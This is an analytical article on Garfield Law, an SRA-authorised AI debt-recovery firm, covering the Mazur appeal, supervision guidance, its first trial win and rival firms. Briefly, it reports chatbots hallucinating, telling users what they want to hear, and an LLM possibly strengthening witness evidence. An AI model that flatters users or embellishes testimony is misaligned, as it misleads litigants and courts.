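Young thought the ruling was wrong, and called it "an obvious absurdity" that an experienced legal executive might be unable to file a document that a newly qualified solicitor could. The ruling also helped his business. In Legal IT Insider's *Garfield Law shares “£7k in 5 minutes” debt recovery*, published two weeks after the judgment, he said law firms had approached him about replacing unregulated staff with AI. By late October he was saying that "several volume firms" saw his model as a way to stay viable.

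The legal benefit of switching was smaller than this suggests. After the ruling, paralegals could still draft claims but apparently could not issue them without a solicitor's approval. A cautious firm would have wanted the same approval for claims drafted by software. A firm that replaced ten paralegals with Garfield's system would have saved on salaries, but its solicitors would have had just as many claims to read.

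### The Court of Appeal reverses the ruling

The Chartered Institute of Legal Executives (CILEX), most of whose members are not themselves authorised to conduct litigation, took the case to the Court of Appeal. The court heard it over three days in February 2026 and allowed the appeal on 31 March. Sir Colin Birss, who had reportedly praised Garfield in 2024, gave the main judgment.

Birss split the statutory phrase in two. The "conduct of litigation" means the tasks, such as issuing a claim. To "carry on" the conduct of litigation means to direct and control those tasks and take responsibility for them. When a clerk files a claim for a solicitor, the solicitor is therefore carrying on the litigation, and the clerk commits no offence provided that the solicitor keeps the responsibility, including the duties to the client and the court.

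Birss relied heavily on history. In 1883 the House of Lords held that law stationers who took wills to the probate registry for solicitors had done nothing wrong, because a real solicitor was behind every application. In 1940 it ordered a solicitor to pay costs over a case he had left to an unqualified clerk, but Lord Atkin remarked that the "machinery of justice" would not work without such clerks. Birss inferred that Parliament knew in 2007 that solicitors delegated work to unqualified people, and had not meant to outlaw the practice.

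The best opposing argument relied on the Act's exemptions, which expressly allow supervised staff to prepare property documents and probate papers but include no equivalent for litigation. The Legal Services Board thought this was decisive. Birss accepted that it could support the Board's reading, but said that each reserved activity had its own history and that it was unsafe to draw conclusions about one from another. This is probably the weakest part of his reasoning. But the Board's reading would mean that Parliament had made a common practice a crime without mentioning it, and courts interpret unclear criminal offences narrowly.

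Solicitors must still supervise properly, and the regulators decide the details. Birss said some work would need approval in advance. For routine work, the solicitor might only need to meet the employee regularly and check a sample of their work.

### The SRA's exception for simple debt claims

The SRA had argued for a stricter rule. It said an unauthorised person must not be the one exercising professional judgement over a case, even if the solicitor remained legally responsible. *Unpicking the Mazur muddle* (2026), a note from Brick Court Chambers, the chambers of the Legal Services Board's barrister, says the SRA and the Law Society both wanted a solicitor to specifically approve each step.

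In a concession particularly relevant to Garfield, the SRA accepted that unauthorised staff could start simple debt claims without a solicitor seeing each one, if the firm had rigorous controls and detailed instructions. Its example was a flow chart telling staff what to do, what to consider and when to ask for help. Its barrister acknowledged that the solicitor might not know a particular claim existed. The Law Society, which had initially insisted on approval in every case, then adopted the same exception.

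CILEX replied that this amounted to conceding the argument. If a clerk commits no offence by issuing a claim that no solicitor has seen, it must be because the solicitor is still responsible for it. This was a good point, and the court reached essentially the same conclusion.

The coded rules in Garfield's system were developed from a flow chart of this kind. Even under the rule the SRA argued for, Young might therefore not have had to read every undefended claim, provided the court allowed software at least as much latitude as a clerk following a chart.

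### Fines instead of prison

The Court of Appeal later made small amendments to its judgment. Legal Futures reported that the Law Society had at first advised that inadequate supervision could amount to the criminal offence. After the amendments, the Law Society changed its guidance to say that if a firm has a system of delegation and supervision, the adequacy of that system is a regulatory matter. A solicitor who supervises badly could therefore face action by the SRA, but not prosecution for that alone.

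Lady Justice Andrews, agreeing with Birss, said there is still an offence if the unauthorised person is not really acting on the solicitor's behalf. CILEX had accepted that a solicitor who took a year's sabbatical could not claim responsibility for litigation conducted during it, though one who took a week's holiday could. This matters in practice for Garfield because it has only one solicitor. Its system could keep issuing claims while Young was away for a week, if he had set it up to do so, but the firm would need another solicitor if he fell ill for a year.

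Coupland (2026), the chief executive of CILEX, wrote on 15 May that there would be no further appeal in *Mazur*. The original parties had already settled their dispute. The ruling weakened Young's sales pitch, because firms no longer needed to replace unauthorised staff to stay within the law.

### Which steps in a Garfield case count

The court declined to give a full list of the tasks that count as conducting litigation, but identified some on each side of the line. Birss took most of the tasks outside it from a Law Society list that nobody had challenged, so he called them only "unlikely" to count. Applied to Garfield's work, the position is roughly this:

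| Step | Conduct of litigation? |
|---|---|
| Sending a chaser or letter before action | Unlikely |
| Writing to the debtor about a complaint | Unlikely |
| Collecting invoices, messages and photographs | Unlikely |
| Issuing the claim | Yes |
| Serving particulars of claim or a reply to the defence | Yes |
| Requesting default judgment | Probably, as a formal step |
| Preparing witness statements | Unsettled |
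| Signing the statement of truth on a claim | Unlikely |
| Instructing a barrister | Unlikely |

Two High Court judges have treated preparing a witness statement as conducting litigation, but another decision reached the opposite conclusion. Garfield's system drafts witness statements for defended claims. Young would be unwise to assume that this work is unreserved, although as a solicitor he can do it lawfully whether or not it is reserved.

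### Applying a ruling about clerks to software

The judgment does not mention AI. Its examples all involve people, apart from passing references to the court's computer systems. One can apply it to Garfield by treating the AI either as a tool that Young uses or as something like a clerk to whom he delegates.

If the AI is a tool, Young issues the claims himself, just as a solicitor who files a claim by computer does. If it is like a clerk, he may delegate to it as long as he remains responsible. Either way, the practical question is whether Young directs and controls the work. Alex Cook, senior partner at Helix Law, has played down the firm's use of AI by pointing out that it has "a lone qualified solicitor" behind it, but the arrangement legally depends on that solicitor.

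The court's reasoning about responsibility extends easily to software. Lord Atkin said in 1940 that it made no difference to the court whether the solicitor or "his servant or agent" did the work, and it is hard to see why a computer should be different. Software may even be a simpler case than a human agent, because it can't take responsibility away from the solicitor, which was the danger in *Baxter*.

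Control is more difficult because the safeguards that apply to clerks do not work on a language model. A supervisor can ask a clerk why they did something, and a good clerk will stop when a case looks odd. Clerks can also lose their jobs, and the SRA can restrict their employment, as it did with Middleton. Coded rules, however, will not skip a step through tiredness or haste. A solicitor can reasonably rely on them for the order of events and the deadlines, but has more reason to check how the language model has interpreted a debtor's angry email.

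Sampling should therefore be lawful for an undefended claim on a clear invoice. This is the kind of routine work Birss had in mind, and the SRA chose simple debt claims as its exception. A counterclaim about defective building work requires much more judgement, and a solicitor who sent the system's response without reading it would be in a weaker position. No court has ruled on either situation, and because Young reads everything, Garfield is unlikely to provide a test case soon.

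### The SRA's new guidance

The SRA published revised supervision guidance on 12 June 2026 (SRA, 2026). Legal Futures' *SRA rewrites supervision guidance after Mazur ruling* reported that the document grew from nine pages to 24. The guidance creates no new rules, but the SRA will consider it when deciding whether a firm has broken existing ones.

AI gets two short paragraphs. In the SRA's *Effective supervision*, the regulator tells firms to consider what effective supervision of AI-generated work looks like in practice, and to make sure that the output receives "appropriate human review, scrutiny and professional judgement". An authorised individual must retain ultimate responsibility. (Legal Futures described this passage as being about using AI to support supervision, but it is mainly about supervising the AI.)

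The word "appropriate" leaves open whether a person must review every output or whether reviewing a sample is enough for low-risk work. The rest of the guidance gives some support for sampling. The SRA says that a supervisor may need some awareness of every file when the work is high-risk, but that a small sample may be reasonable when the work is broadly low-risk and standardised. The sample should include work that the employee has not asked the supervisor to look at. For Garfield, that would mean choosing some claims at random as well as those the system flags.

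The SRA also accepts that a solicitor can direct cases through a clear standard process, provided that staff refer anything unusual to the supervisor. Firms should record why they chose their arrangements and be able to show that a solicitor directed the progress of any case. Garfield's system logs what its users do, which should make some of this easy. Other parts of the guidance don't fit software at all, such as the statement that supervision should always include some direct discussion with the person being supervised.

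Two of the fictional case studies are warnings for a firm like Garfield, though neither mentions AI. In one, six paralegals use a template to advise clients on a developer's leases. The developer changes its standard terms, nobody updates the template, and the firm gives wrong advice unnoticed for more than five years. It is fined £15,000. A coded rule about interest or court deadlines could go out of date in the same way if the law changed and nobody edited the code. Sampling would catch the error only if the reviewer compared the document with the current law, not just with the template.

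In the other case study, a claims firm gives 12 paralegals a process map and a part-time supervisor with little relevant experience. Some follow the map regardless of what defendants tell them and keep sending identical letters. The fine is £30,000. The equivalent for Garfield would be a system that demands money again in April from a debtor who has written that he paid in March.

Young could reduce both risks without reading every chaser letter. He could check a sample of letters and undefended claims, recheck the coded rules whenever the law changes, and read every reply from a debtor who disputes the debt. He could also keep reading all the papers in defended claims, which are still rare enough to take little of his time.

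## The trial of 14 May 2026 and what the authorisation contributed

Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelance human resources consultant, worked for a hospitality business that refused to pay her fees of £7,000. She told Computer Weekly that recovering the money felt as if it "could be too stressful, expensive and time-consuming". She used Garfield's system for every step before the hearing, and her claim was the firm's first to reach trial.

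### From the first letter to the judgment

The system drafted a letter before action. The business did not pay, so the system drafted particulars of claim and the firm issued the claim. Garfield had issued its first claims in the summer of 2025, so the case reached trial less than a year after issue.

The business hired solicitors, disputed the debt and counterclaimed. Taquidir said the counterclaim "was intended to intimidate me". Neither she nor the firm has said how much it was for or what it alleged, but it meant she could lose more money. A claimant who loses an ordinary small claim loses what she spent on it, but if there is a counterclaim, she can also end up owing the other side money.

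The system analysed the counterclaim and drafted a response. According to Legal Futures, it then produced the directions questionnaire, four witness statements and the trial bundle. Mediation is compulsory for a claim of this size, so the two sides presumably tried it without reaching a settlement. Nobody has mentioned a skeleton argument, which the system can also draft, so the barrister may have written his own or not used one.

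Taquidir decided not to present the case herself. Young asked the clerks at One Essex Court, a set of barristers' chambers he knew from his City career, for the names of junior barristers. She chose Dominic Li, and the firm instructed him shortly before the trial. Li found that the system had miscalculated the interest.

The three-hour hearing took place at Wandsworth County Court in south-west London on 14 May 2026, with a barrister on each side. Li said the case "turned on the existence and terms of an oral agreement". A spoken contract is usually as binding as a written one, but the person relying on it has to prove what the two sides said, so the judge had to decide whose memory to trust. Young wrote in a LinkedIn post, quoted in Bar and Bench's *In a first, AI law firm helps HR consultant win trial*, that there were numerous witnesses and "extensive cross-examination".

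The judge reserved judgment, meaning she gave her decision later. Small claims judges usually decide on the day, so she may have found the case difficult, or the three hours may have run out. She awarded Taquidir the full £7,000 and dismissed the counterclaim.

The delay probably explains why reports give different dates for the win. The Law Gazette put the award in June. Most likely, the trial took place on 14 May, the decision came in early June and press coverage began on 22 June. Owens refers to a "June 22 trial", but 22 June was the date of the article, which elsewhere correctly says that the case was heard the month before.

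Slaughter and May saw no public sign that the defendant planned to appeal. No one has reported whether the defendant has paid the £7,000 judgment, although some headlines implied that the money had already been received.

### How much rests on the firm's word

The court's judgment is unreported, which is normal for a small claim. Almost everything known about the case comes from Garfield, its client or the barrister it hired, and all three were on the winning side. Nobody has published the defendant's name or its version of events.

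The basic facts are probably right, because a solicitor who invented a court victory would risk his career and the defendant's lawyers would have noticed. There is less reason to rely on the firm's account of how good the papers were. Legal Cheek's *AI law firm wins court case in UK first* quoted Li calling them "more than sufficient for the purposes of this trial". His opinion is some evidence, since he had to work from them, but the firm had also hired him.

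Young told Legal Futures that the judge "must have been aware" of the system because its name appeared throughout the court papers. The judge did not comment on it, and he took her silence as "a true compliment". It is a faint compliment, because a judge deciding whether two people made a deal has no particular reason to review the drafting and might not mention it unless something had gone badly wrong.

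Accounts differ on whether a lawyer checked the papers. Robbie (2026), in *AI law firm wins court case in legal profession first*, wrote that the firm won "without a single lawyer overseeing the pre-trial work". This contradicts Young, who has said since the launch that he reads each document before it goes out. Legal Cheek wrote that no lawyer was "handling" the pre-trial work, which could be true if it means that no lawyer drafted the documents. The Civil Justice Council's interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (February 2026), also described all of the firm's documents as subject to oversight by a human lawyer. Solicitor News' *SRA-regulated AI law firm wins first court case* described the firm's model as automated drafting with human legal oversight.

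Young also had a strong reason to check this case. The High Court's ruling in *Mazur* was in force for much of the case, and his best answer to that ruling was that a solicitor approved every court document. Leaving a defended claim unread would have been reckless. He very probably read the papers, but he has not said what he changed, so nobody outside the firm can tell how much of their quality came from the system.

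### What it cost her

Most reports said that Taquidir paid about £400, and some presented this as the cost of the whole case. Robbie wrote that it cost her less than 1,000 Australian dollars. Computer Weekly more carefully described the £400 as "Garfield AI fees".

Court fees came to twice as much, at £801 for a claim of this size, which matches the figure of about £800 in 中国新闻周刊. (The magazine gave the debt as £5,000. With interest, that would fall in the same fee band, so the court fees don't show which figure is right, but every other report gives about £7,000.)

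Her known costs were therefore about £1,200. The barrister's fee and who paid it are unknown, as several readers noticed in comments on the Legal Cheek article. One pointed out that if the £400 included Li's fee, he had worked for very little, and that if the firm had paid him itself, it could hardly do so for every client. Either is possible. The firm had good reason to subsidise its first trial, and Young remarked that three hours in front of a judge is "incredibly useful for a junior barrister", which suggests that some might accept a low fee for the experience.

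The table shows how much the missing figure matters, assuming that Taquidir paid the barrister's fee herself and, after winning, recovered the court fees and £100 in fixed costs for issuing the claim. It leaves out the counterclaim and small items such as travel.

| Barrister's fee (assumed) | Kept if she wins and collects | Lost if she loses | Chance of success needed to break even |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
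| £0 | £6,700 | £1,201 | 15% |
| £500 | £6,200 | £1,701 | 22% |
| £1,500 | £5,200 | £2,701 | 34% |

The claim made financial sense on any of these figures unless her case was weak. Hiring a conventional lawyer, which the magazine said would cost £1,500 to £3,000, might have made sense too. If that price included the hearing, she would have needed a 29% to 48% chance of winning to break even. A £7,000 debt is large enough to justify some legal fees, but the £2,000 invoice that plumbers like King write off usually isn't.

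But the magazine's estimate may be too low for this case. At £200 an hour, £3,000 buys 15 hours of a solicitor's time, which is not much for a claim, a counterclaim, four witness statements and a trial. Taquidir would also have had to pay before she knew the result, and Young said she "could not afford to pay lawyers". For someone in that position, being able to pay the firm a little at a time matters more than the fact that the claim would have been profitable on average.

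### Whose words are in a witness statement?

A witness statement is a written account of what someone saw, heard or did. In most civil cases it replaces the evidence the witness would otherwise give aloud, and the other side's barrister then questions the witness about it. Under the general rules, it should be in the witness's own words if practicable. If somebody else chose the words, the judge can't easily tell what the witness remembers.

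This matters most when a case depends on a conversation. If a freelancer's colleague says, "I think they talked about her day rate," and an LLM tidies this into "I heard them agree her day rate," it has turned weak evidence of a contract into strong evidence.

The system can also do harm by asking leading questions, such as "Did he agree to pay £400 a day?" instead of "What did he say about payment?" If one model drafts all the statements in a case, they may share phrases that make honest witnesses sound as though they rehearsed together.

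Solicitors polished witness statements long before AI, but an LLM makes the polishing cheaper and harder to notice. The Business and Property Courts, which hear larger commercial disputes, have a stricter practice direction designed to keep a lawyer's leading questions and embellishments out of the evidence.

The High Court considered this in April 2026 in *Godwin v Godwin*, a dispute between two brothers over how to lay their father's body to rest. One brother and his former wife had used ChatGPT on their statements. They said they had written the first drafts themselves and that ChatGPT had not added, removed or rearranged any words. They did not produce those drafts, so the judge could not check. Their statements mentioned only limited help from a "digital assistant", a phrase the judge found so unusual that he thought ChatGPT might have supplied it. He decided to treat their evidence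 cautiously. The law firm Reed Smith's note on the case, *(A)I believe that the facts stated in this witness statement are true*, concluded that once a witness has used AI, a court may be unable to tell cosmetic help from influence on the substance.

In June the Court of Appeal dealt with a more extreme example in a criminal case, *R v FGD*. A complainant's phone contained AI-generated practice questions for cross-examination, with suggested answers. The court held that this was coaching, which English law forbids whether a person or a program does it, and said judges might have to exclude evidence in an extreme case.

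Garfield's witness statements were probably lawful. Small claims are exempt from most of the rules on evidence, and the law firm CMS noted that the format of witness statements is much less strict there than in cases like *Godwin*. The witnesses also faced extensive cross-examination, the traditional test of whether a statement reflects what a witness remembers. The judge then found for Taquidir, so presumably accepted the important parts of her evidence. Without the judgment, we cannot tell whether the defendant's barrister asked how the statements had been written.

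The firm may also have better records than the witnesses in *Godwin* had. Its system keeps the client's side of the conversation, so Young could compare what Taquidir typed with what the LLM wrote from it. This would be less useful for any other witnesses. If each of them gave the system an account directly, the firm can show what changed, but if Taquidir typed in what she expected them to say, the first draft was in someone else's words before the LLM processed it. The firm has not said which method it uses.

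### The Civil Justice Council's proposals

The rules may soon become stricter. In its interim report of 17 February 2026, a working group of the Civil Justice Council, chaired by Sir Colin Birss, proposed that lawyers should declare that AI had not generated the content of a trial witness statement, including by strengthening, diluting or rephrasing what the witness had said. Under the proposal, lawyers could still use AI that only transcribed the witness's words. CMS reported that the Law Society and the Bar Council both supported a declaration.

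The working group was much more relaxed about claim forms, defences and skeleton arguments, proposing no new rules as long as the document names the lawyer taking professional responsibility for it. It mentioned Garfield as a firm that already used AI to produce "simple documents" such as particulars of claim. In the middle of the year, after reading the responses, the council said it would keep exploring "proportionate transparency", but only for witness statements, according to Legal Futures' *Civil and criminal courts put focus on witnesses’ use of AI*.

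The final report came out at the end of October with 15 recommendations. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*, the council wants the Civil Procedure Rule Committee to write a new practice direction on AI. Lawyers would not have to declare using AI for claims and legal arguments or name the tools, but would remain responsible for the accuracy of these documents.

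A witness of fact would have to declare that no AI tool had "generated or influenced" the substantive content of the statement. The working group said it was concerned with the result and not the tool, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026). The declaration would therefore not ban any particular product, as Carolino (2026) pointed out in *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings*. A witness could still use AI to correct spelling.

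"Influenced" is vague. Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* reported lawyers' worries that it could cover even routine preparation and research. If a chatbot suggests that a witness look up an old email, and the email helps her remember events, AI has arguably influenced her statement, although it has probably improved the evidence.

The recommendations suit most of Garfield's work, because the council accepts AI-drafted claims if a named lawyer takes responsibility for them, as already happens at the firm. But if the declaration for witness statements applied to small claims, Taquidir and her witnesses could not safely have signed it for statements that an LLM had written from their answers. Garfield would have to redesign that part of its system. It could ask open questions and put each answer unchanged into a numbered paragraph. The statements would be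 less tidy, but a judge might find them more convincing.

None of this is in force. The rule committee has to draft the practice direction and decide whether it covers small claims. Litigants in person were outside the working group's remit, but so many people raised the issue that the group asked the council and the rule committee to consider guidance "as a matter of urgency". Birss has separately suggested a strict limit on the number of pages litigants in person can use to set out their cases, to help judges who are struggling with long AI-drafted claims.

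### Four ways to bring the same claim

Young says that without Garfield the case "would not have existed". Whether that is true, and how much the SRA's authorisation mattered, depends partly on how else Taquidir could have sued.

If the founders had sold the same software without applying to the SRA for authorisation, the company could not lawfully have issued the claim. The claimant would have had to file it herself, followed by the response to the counterclaim and the directions questionnaire. This would have been manageable, because the court lets people claim online and the software could have told her what to enter and when.

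Without the authorisation, the result might have looked much the same, but the bigger difference would have been in who was responsible for it. No solicitor would have had to read the drafts, and if the software had missed a deadline, Taquidir would have had no compulsory insurance or Legal Ombudsman to turn to.

Lyle Hopkins, an Oxford doctoral student with no legal training, used an AI chatbot to win a case against the energy company SSE as a litigant in person. Rose (2026), in *The student who used AI to win his claim against energy giant*, described how SSE had been pursuing him for £1,091 over a defunct electricity meter. Hopkins used AI to prepare a bundle of more than 100 pages, a skeleton argument with case law and a plan for cross-examination. When SSE served evidence late, he responded with a second bundle within a day. He then presented his case against a barrister at Oxford County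 Court.

The judge declared that he did not owe the money and awarded him £750 for distress and inconvenience, plus interest and expenses. He said, "AI was the difference between coping and not."

He started with an early version of ChatGPT, which often hallucinated and was bad at checking the law. His claim for £250 for damage to his credit score failed because it did not appear to be a legally recognisable claim, and he had not proved a loss anyway. He found better case law with newer models about three weeks before the hearing, too late to reshape the claim. He said that if he had used Claude Fable from the start, he would probably have claimed around £5,000, included harassment and dropped the part about his credit score. He warned others to check every reference, and said that current AIs "tend to want to tell you what you want to hear".

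A solicitor might have spotted the weak £250 claim at the outset. But Garfield would not have helped Hopkins, because he was disputing a bill rather than collecting a debt. Its system also would not have proposed the case law in his skeleton argument. General chatbots can help with far more kinds of dispute than Garfield can.

Hopkins is not a typical litigant, because he is a part-time software engineer with a lot of experience of AI and the energy ombudsman had already found in his favour. People who lose with a chatbot's help are also less likely to contact a journalist. His win shows that the route can work, but it is weak evidence of how often it does.

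Members of the public can hire many barristers without a solicitor, under the public access scheme. Taquidir could have paid one to draft the claim and appear at the trial. Most of these barristers are not authorised to conduct litigation, so she would normally have filed the papers and dealt with the court herself. The drafting would probably have been at least as good as the system's, and a barrister can also cite cases and advise on whether the claim is likely to succeed. Hiring a barrister would almost certainly have cost more than £400.

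She could also have combined two of these routes by preparing the papers with a chatbot and hiring a barrister only for the hearing. That would have been close to what happened, except that Young would not have been involved.

| Route | Who files the claim | Who checks the papers | Protection against mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garfield | The firm | A solicitor | Insurance, Ombudsman, SRA |
| Unauthorised company | The client | Perhaps nobody qualified | An ordinary claim against the company |
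| Chatbot | The client | The client | Very little |
| Barrister instructed directly | Usually the client | The barrister, if asked to | Insurance, Ombudsman, Bar Standards Board |

### What the authorisation made possible

Garfield legally needed the authorisation to issue and run the claim as Taquidir's law firm. The authorisation also brought the protections in the table and made hiring Li simpler, because barristers routinely take instructions from solicitors' firms. An unregulated software company could not normally have instructed him in the same way.

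But a freelancer did not need the authorisation to win a small claim with AI-drafted papers. She always had the right to sue in her own name. Young leaves out this option when he says the case would not have existed because she couldn't afford lawyers. Hopkins couldn't afford a lawyer either, and won without any law firm.

It is harder to say whether Taquidir would have taken it. She had found the prospect of suing stressful even before the counterclaim arrived, and said she kept going afterwards because "I knew I had accessible, cost-effective and competent support". Many people with only a chatbot to help them would give up on receiving a solicitor's letter that threatened them with a bill. The authorisation may have helped by making the support trustworthy, since a regulated firm can truthfully tell a nervous client that a solicitor is responsible for her case, but Taquidir hasn't said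 that the firm's status influenced her.

Other things contributed at least as much to the result:

- **The merits.** The judge believed that there was an agreement and that the business owed the money. No drafting could have rescued the claim if she hadn't.
- **The barrister.** A dispute about a conversation depends heavily on cross-examination, and Li did all of it. He also corrected the interest.
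- **The design.** The coded rules kept track of the steps and deadlines, and missing one could have ended the claim before anyone heard it.
- **The price.** Small fees for each document let her start without committing to a large bill.

One Legal Cheek reader wrote that the AI "drafted some documents and a barrister won the case". This understates the system's contribution, because a claim needs months of paperwork before a barrister can win it, but it is more accurate than headlines about an AI beating human lawyers. Young himself said that "AI did not replace the judge, the barrister or the legal system".

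One win can't support the larger conclusions that some people drew from it. Mark Lewis, a lawyer at Stephenson Harwood, told Computer Weekly that it validated the platform and showed that AI of this kind, used properly, "works as it should". Long called it "an important proof point". Suppose that a claimant with Taquidir's evidence would win 65% of the time with good papers and 55% of the time with mediocre ones. Her victory is then only about 1.2 times as likely with good papers, so it is barely evidence that hers were good. It does show that the papers were good enough to get a disputed claim to trial against a represented opponent, and that nothing in them was bad enough to lose the case.

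The trial is even weaker evidence of whether the SRA was right to authorise the firm. The regulator's main worry was that mistakes would harm clients, and a single success can't show how often that happens. Owens wrote that the SRA's chief executive "now has a data point", which is about right as long as the trial is treated as only one.

### Was it a world first?

Garfield announced the case as the first trial won "with the support of a regulated AI lawyer anywhere in the world". On LinkedIn, Young went further and called it "the first trial ever won by an AI lawyer against human opposition, anywhere, ever". The Law Gazette noted that "some killjoys" had questioned the first version.

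The first version may well be true, but mainly because it is so narrow. Garfield was the first firm of its kind authorised in England and Wales, so it had a head start on being the first such firm to win a trial. The phrase "regulated AI lawyer" is also misleading, since the SRA regulates the firm and its solicitor, and the system tells users that it isn't a lawyer.

Young's LinkedIn version is wrong if it means that an AI argued the case, because Li did. If it means only that someone used AI-drafted papers to win a trial against lawyers, this was very unlikely to be the first such win. By October 2025, official guidance for judges in England and Wales warned that unrepresented litigants were using chatbots, sometimes as their only source of advice. Some of those litigants had surely won, given the enormous number of small claims heard around the world. Nobody can name the first, because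 courts don't generally record which documents an AI helped to write.

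## Other technology-based law firms and the regulator's approach, 2026

When the SRA announced Garfield's authorisation, Paul Philip said it was "likely to be the first of many AI-driven law firms", New Law Journal reported. Whether he was right depends on which firms count as AI-driven. By December 2026, only one other SRA-regulated firm was known to sell legal answers directly from software, and its founder prefers not to call the software AI. A small but growing number of other firms have solicitors who rely heavily on AI.

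### LawFairy

Raj Panasar, a corporate finance partner at Hogan Lovells, learned to code and left in 2021 to build software that applies the law as fixed rules. The SRA authorised his firm, LawFairy, in February 2026. Legal Futures' *Non-AI technology-only law firm authorised by SRA* described it as the second technology-only firm, after Garfield.

LawFairy started with immigration, where the right to a visa often depends on precise criteria such as a salary threshold or length of residence. Users enter their circumstances online and pay £149 for a report on whether they qualify and why. The software covers more than 70 immigration and nationality routes and can create some application documents. The law restricts who may give immigration advice, so LawFairy needed a regulator's permission even though it doesn't go to court.

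LawFairy is split between two companies, according to its launch announcement (LawFairy, 2026). LawFairy Services Limited holds the authorisation and serves clients, using technology developed and licensed to it by LawFairy Limited, which the SRA does not regulate. The SRA therefore has no direct authority over the company that builds the software. But under the SRA's code, a firm remains accountable for work it contracts out, so a client who receives a wrong report can still complain about LawFairy Services.

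LawFairy's first completed consumer case involved a Swiss man, "Tony", whose immigration adviser had prepared his application under the wrong visa category. According to Rose (2026), in *First satisfied client for groundbreaking technology-only law firm*, the firm's software identified the correct category. The firm put him in touch the same day with Jasmine Ashley-Tagoe, a consultant solicitor at Setfords. She found further unresolved issues and took the corrected application through to approval in September.

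The software did well at the task it was built for, which a human adviser had got wrong. But a solicitor found the other problems, so Tony might have filed a faulty application if he had stopped at the £149 report. This is also only one case, and the firm chose to publicise it.

### Why some reports call it an AI firm

Global Legal Post headlined its article *SRA authorises new AI-powered law firm LawFairy*, and Thomas wrote that LawFairy delivers its services entirely through AI. Legal Futures called the same product "non-AI". Some people call rule-based software "symbolic AI", but Panasar avoids the term because most people now associate AI with LLMs. He also has a commercial reason to avoid it, since he argues that LLMs' probabilistic answers are "fundamentally unsuitable for regulated legal work".

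The SRA's definition of AI mostly supports him. Its warning notice to the profession, *Misuse of AI* (2026), defines AI as technology whose outputs nobody has "explicitly determined or programmed in advance". LawFairy's coded rules seem to fall outside that definition, but the firm also uses generative AI in its interface, which falls inside it.

How much this matters depends on what the interface does, which LawFairy's announcement leaves unclear. A language model that only rewords questions can do little damage, but one that also turns a user's typed account into facts for the rules to work on could misread a date, as Garfield's can.

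Garfield's language model also works under coded rules, but it drafts the letters and claims, while LawFairy's does not help decide the legal conclusion.

### How the two firms' risks differ

| | Garfield | LawFairy |
|---|---|---|
| Likely source of error | The LLM misreads a document or misstates a fact | A rule is missing or out of date, or the user enters a wrong fact |
| Human involvement | A solicitor checks each document | Lawyers design and test the rules, with no routine check of each report |
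| Main risk to the client | Losing a debt of up to £10,000, plus costs | A refused visa, or giving up on a valid application |
| When a lawyer steps in | Before the first letter goes out | After the report, at another firm, if the client chooses to pay |

Panasar told Legal Futures that the software needed no ongoing supervision because immigration lawyers and others had tested it thousands of times. That is not many tests for 70 routes. If there were 5,000, spread evenly, each route would have had about 71. If an unusual exception affects one applicant in 500 on some route, 71 random tests would have an 87% chance of missing it. Lawyers who deliberately tested awkward cases would do better, but only with exceptions they thought of.

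The rules also need updating, and Panasar said he would adjust them whenever legislation or a court ruling changed the law. The Home Office changes the Immigration Rules several times a year, so somebody has to notice each change and update every route it affects. The firm with the lease template in the SRA's 2026 supervision guidance got into trouble because it had not kept the template up to date.

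Nick Leale, a lawyer at CM Murray, had a broader objection. He told Global Legal Post that law is "fundamentally interpretative", because people have to apply it to facts that nobody foresaw. LawFairy's head of commercial, Sebastian Jenks, told Thomas that when a case needs judgement, such as one about an applicant's credibility or the right to family life, the software organises the evidence and flags the case for a human rather than trying to decide it.

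That is a good answer if the software can identify such cases. Identifying them should be easy when the route calls for judgement, but harder when an application looks simple but has a hidden complication. For example, a worker who earns slightly less than the salary threshold might qualify under an exception. If the software misses the exception, the worker may leave the country without speaking to a solicitor.

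LawFairy has therefore gone further than Garfield in removing the human check, in a field where mistakes can lead to people losing their jobs or homes. But the firm should be able to trace every report that a bad rule affected. For people who can't afford a solicitor at the outset, a £149 report may also be much better than guessing.

### Firms where lawyers use AI heavily

*The AI-native law firm* (Vajpei and Mishra, 2025) uses "AI-native" for firms that build their service around AI from the start, and it includes Garfield. At most of the firms that adopted the label in 2026, however, clients deal with a lawyer, who gives the advice, and AI does much of the reading and drafting.

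Conclusive Legal, which the SRA regulates, launched on 24 November 2026 with fixed prices for civil and commercial litigation. Its founder, the solicitor Jessica Fitzgerald, describes the AI as a junior lawyer "doing the grunt work", and says a solicitor checks everything before it leaves the firm. Legal Futures' *AI-native litigation firm goes live after SRA approval* (2026) reported that Conclusive's price for a letter before action starts at £795, including a 30-minute call. Garfield charges £7.50 for a letter before action. The two firms barely compete, because Conclusive's listed prices are for cases above the small claims track. Conclusive charges £12,265 for a typical mid-sized case that goes to trial, plus court fees and a barrister.

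Fitzgerald said the AI may use only a library of trusted sources. A model can still misdescribe a genuine source, so her claim that this leaves "no room" for hallucinations is too strong. She also reported that the AI found 151 of 152 issues planted in a test document. The result is impressive, but the test did not measure how well the AI drafts documents, and she gave no figure for false alarms.

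Alecto, a conveyancing firm, is regulated by the Council for Licensed Conveyancers rather than the SRA. Its software reads documents and chases people for replies, while a conveyancer "makes every decision that matters". Rose (2026) reported in *AI-native conveyancing firm raises £15m in seed funding* that Alecto had 85 staff by November and that the firm said it had acted on more than £1 billion of property transactions. Rose also noted that Alecto made only 23 applications to the Land Registry in October, while one large competitor made 10,396.

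Some technology-based law firms have no authorisation. Kyra Law employs solicitors to do AI-assisted commercial work, such as routine fundraising for start-ups, and gained more than 150 clients in about six months. Rose (2026) described the firm as "not currently regulated" in *AI-native startup looking to "redesign how a law firm works"*. That can be lawful because much commercial work isn't a reserved legal activity.

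Philip's forecast has therefore come true only loosely. AI-driven firms are appearing, but at nearly all of them clients still deal with a lawyer. Owens wrote in June 2026 that Garfield was "still" the only AI-only firm licensed in England and Wales, which was correct if LawFairy doesn't count as AI.

### What the SRA has published since

Philip promised that the SRA would monitor Garfield closely, but no findings are known, and the SRA's *News archive* for January to June 2026 lists none. The regulator had larger problems that year, including the suspected theft of about £39.5 million of client money at another firm, PM Law. Sarah Rapson, who replaced Philip in November 2025, wrote in the SRA's *Draft Business Plan and funding requirements* that the organisation needed a "reset" and that its overseer, the Legal Services Board, had taken enforcement action against the SRA.

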